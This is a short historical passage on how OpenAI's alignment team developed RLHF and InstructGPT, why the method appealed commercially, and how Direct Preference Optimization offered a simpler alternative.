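The people who developed the method at OpenAI also worked to put it into use. Christiano recalled that after the 2020 work on summaries, some of his team began applying the results in production, and that Lowe came to lead this effort. InstructGPT was a project of the company's alignment team. Chat made up 8.4 percent of the prompts used for its reward model, compared with 45.6 percent for general text generation, so OpenAI did not set out to build a better chatbot.

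The InstructGPT results would have interested any company selling access to language models. Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A model over 100 times smaller is much cheaper to run. Once a commercial team had seen a result like this, it would probably have adopted the method quickly, whatever it thought about safety. It is harder to estimate when such a team would have run the experiment itself. The best evidence would be internal plans from Google, Amazon and Microsoft from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If they show that teams were already preparing to train language models on human judgments, safety researchers brought adoption forward only slightly.

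Companies could also benefit from human judgments without adopting every part of RLHF. Six months after ChatGPT's release, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to train a language model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In its experiments, the simpler method matched or beat RLHF on summaries and single-turn dialogue. Without OpenAI's work, dialogue researchers might have gone straight to a similar method, since Yi and colleagues had already managed without reinforcement learning.
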